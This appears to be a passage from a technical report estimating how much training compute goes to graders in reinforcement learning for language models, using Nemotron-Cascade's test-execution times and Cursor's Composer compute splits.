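Running tests takes almost no compute, measured in operations, but it can slow training. In the coding stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*, each step produced 1,024 programs, eight for each of 128 prompts. Checking them took an average of 1,172 seconds per batch on eight machines with eight H100 processors each. Starting each check without waiting for the other programs to finish reduced this to 416 seconds.

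If all 64 processors had sat idle during the checks, each batch would have wasted about 21 processor-hours before the change and 7 after it. The real loss was presumably smaller, since the change was meant to let the checks overlap with other work. By comparison, the 72-billion-parameter reward model from the worked example would take about 6 seconds to score the same number of answers on the same processors. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a batch takes 9 × 10^16 operations. The estimate assumes that each processor runs at a quarter of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second.

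Test execution mostly uses ordinary processors, which are much cheaper than the ones that train the model, so the difference in money is smaller than the difference in time. Still, the delay influenced the choice of grader for the final stage, on repairing real software. Running tests there would have meant managing a separate software environment for each problem, which, according to Nvidia's researchers, had limited earlier projects to around 10,000 problems. They replaced tests, which have no parameters, with the 72-billion-parameter similarity judge because it was easier to run and would let them train on more problems.

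Rule-based checks of maths answers are orders of magnitude faster than tests of code, so the grader's share of training time also varies by subject.

### Reinforcement learning's share of all training

The grader's share of total training compute is its share of reinforcement learning compute multiplied by reinforcement learning's share of the total. Reinforcement learning's share has risen a great deal. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers improved language models between 2018 and 2023 mainly by enlarging pretraining, and much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing it a millionfold. They then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on pretrained models.

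The clearest published figures come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, was trained with twenty times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. Digital Applied, a consultancy, reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining. If most of that post-training was reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning's share of total training compute rose from around 5% in Composer 1 to more than half in Composer 1.5.

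Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that was also the starting point for Composer 2. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* cites a chart published by Cursor in which 85% of the compute went to Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning, and 7.5% went to each of the earlier models, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) also gives the 85% figure. Reinforcement learning's share is at most 85%, because the additional training can include other stages, such as further pretraining on code.

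Cursor's figures may not be typical. A company that starts from someone else's model has reason to put nearly all its own compute into later training, while a developer that pretrains its own models must split its compute between the two stages. Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and the split for that model could be different. Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and thinks the method has probably become much more compute-efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

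A share also depends on whether it is measured in operations or money. At the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, an operation in reinforcement learning costs twice as much as one in pretraining. A run that splits its operations equally between the two would spend about two-thirds of its money on reinforcement learning.

As reinforcement learning takes up more of training, the grader's share of total compute can rise even while its share of reinforcement learning compute falls. Suppose a developer spends 5% of its compute on reinforcement learning and the grader takes 31% of that, or 1.6% of the total. Later, the policy is much larger and reinforcement learning takes 85% of the total. The grader takes only 3.8% of that, but this is 3.2% of the total, twice its earlier share. This increase can't continue for long, because reinforcement learning can't take more than 100% of the compute. After that,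 the grader's share depends on its size and on how much it reads and writes.

Developers have published few figures for the grader's share of compute. Cursor's split, as BestHub reports it, gives 85% to later training but doesn't list graders separately. The grader's share could be near zero if executed tests supplied most of the rewards, or about a quarter of all compute if a learned grader took 31% of the work throughout later training.
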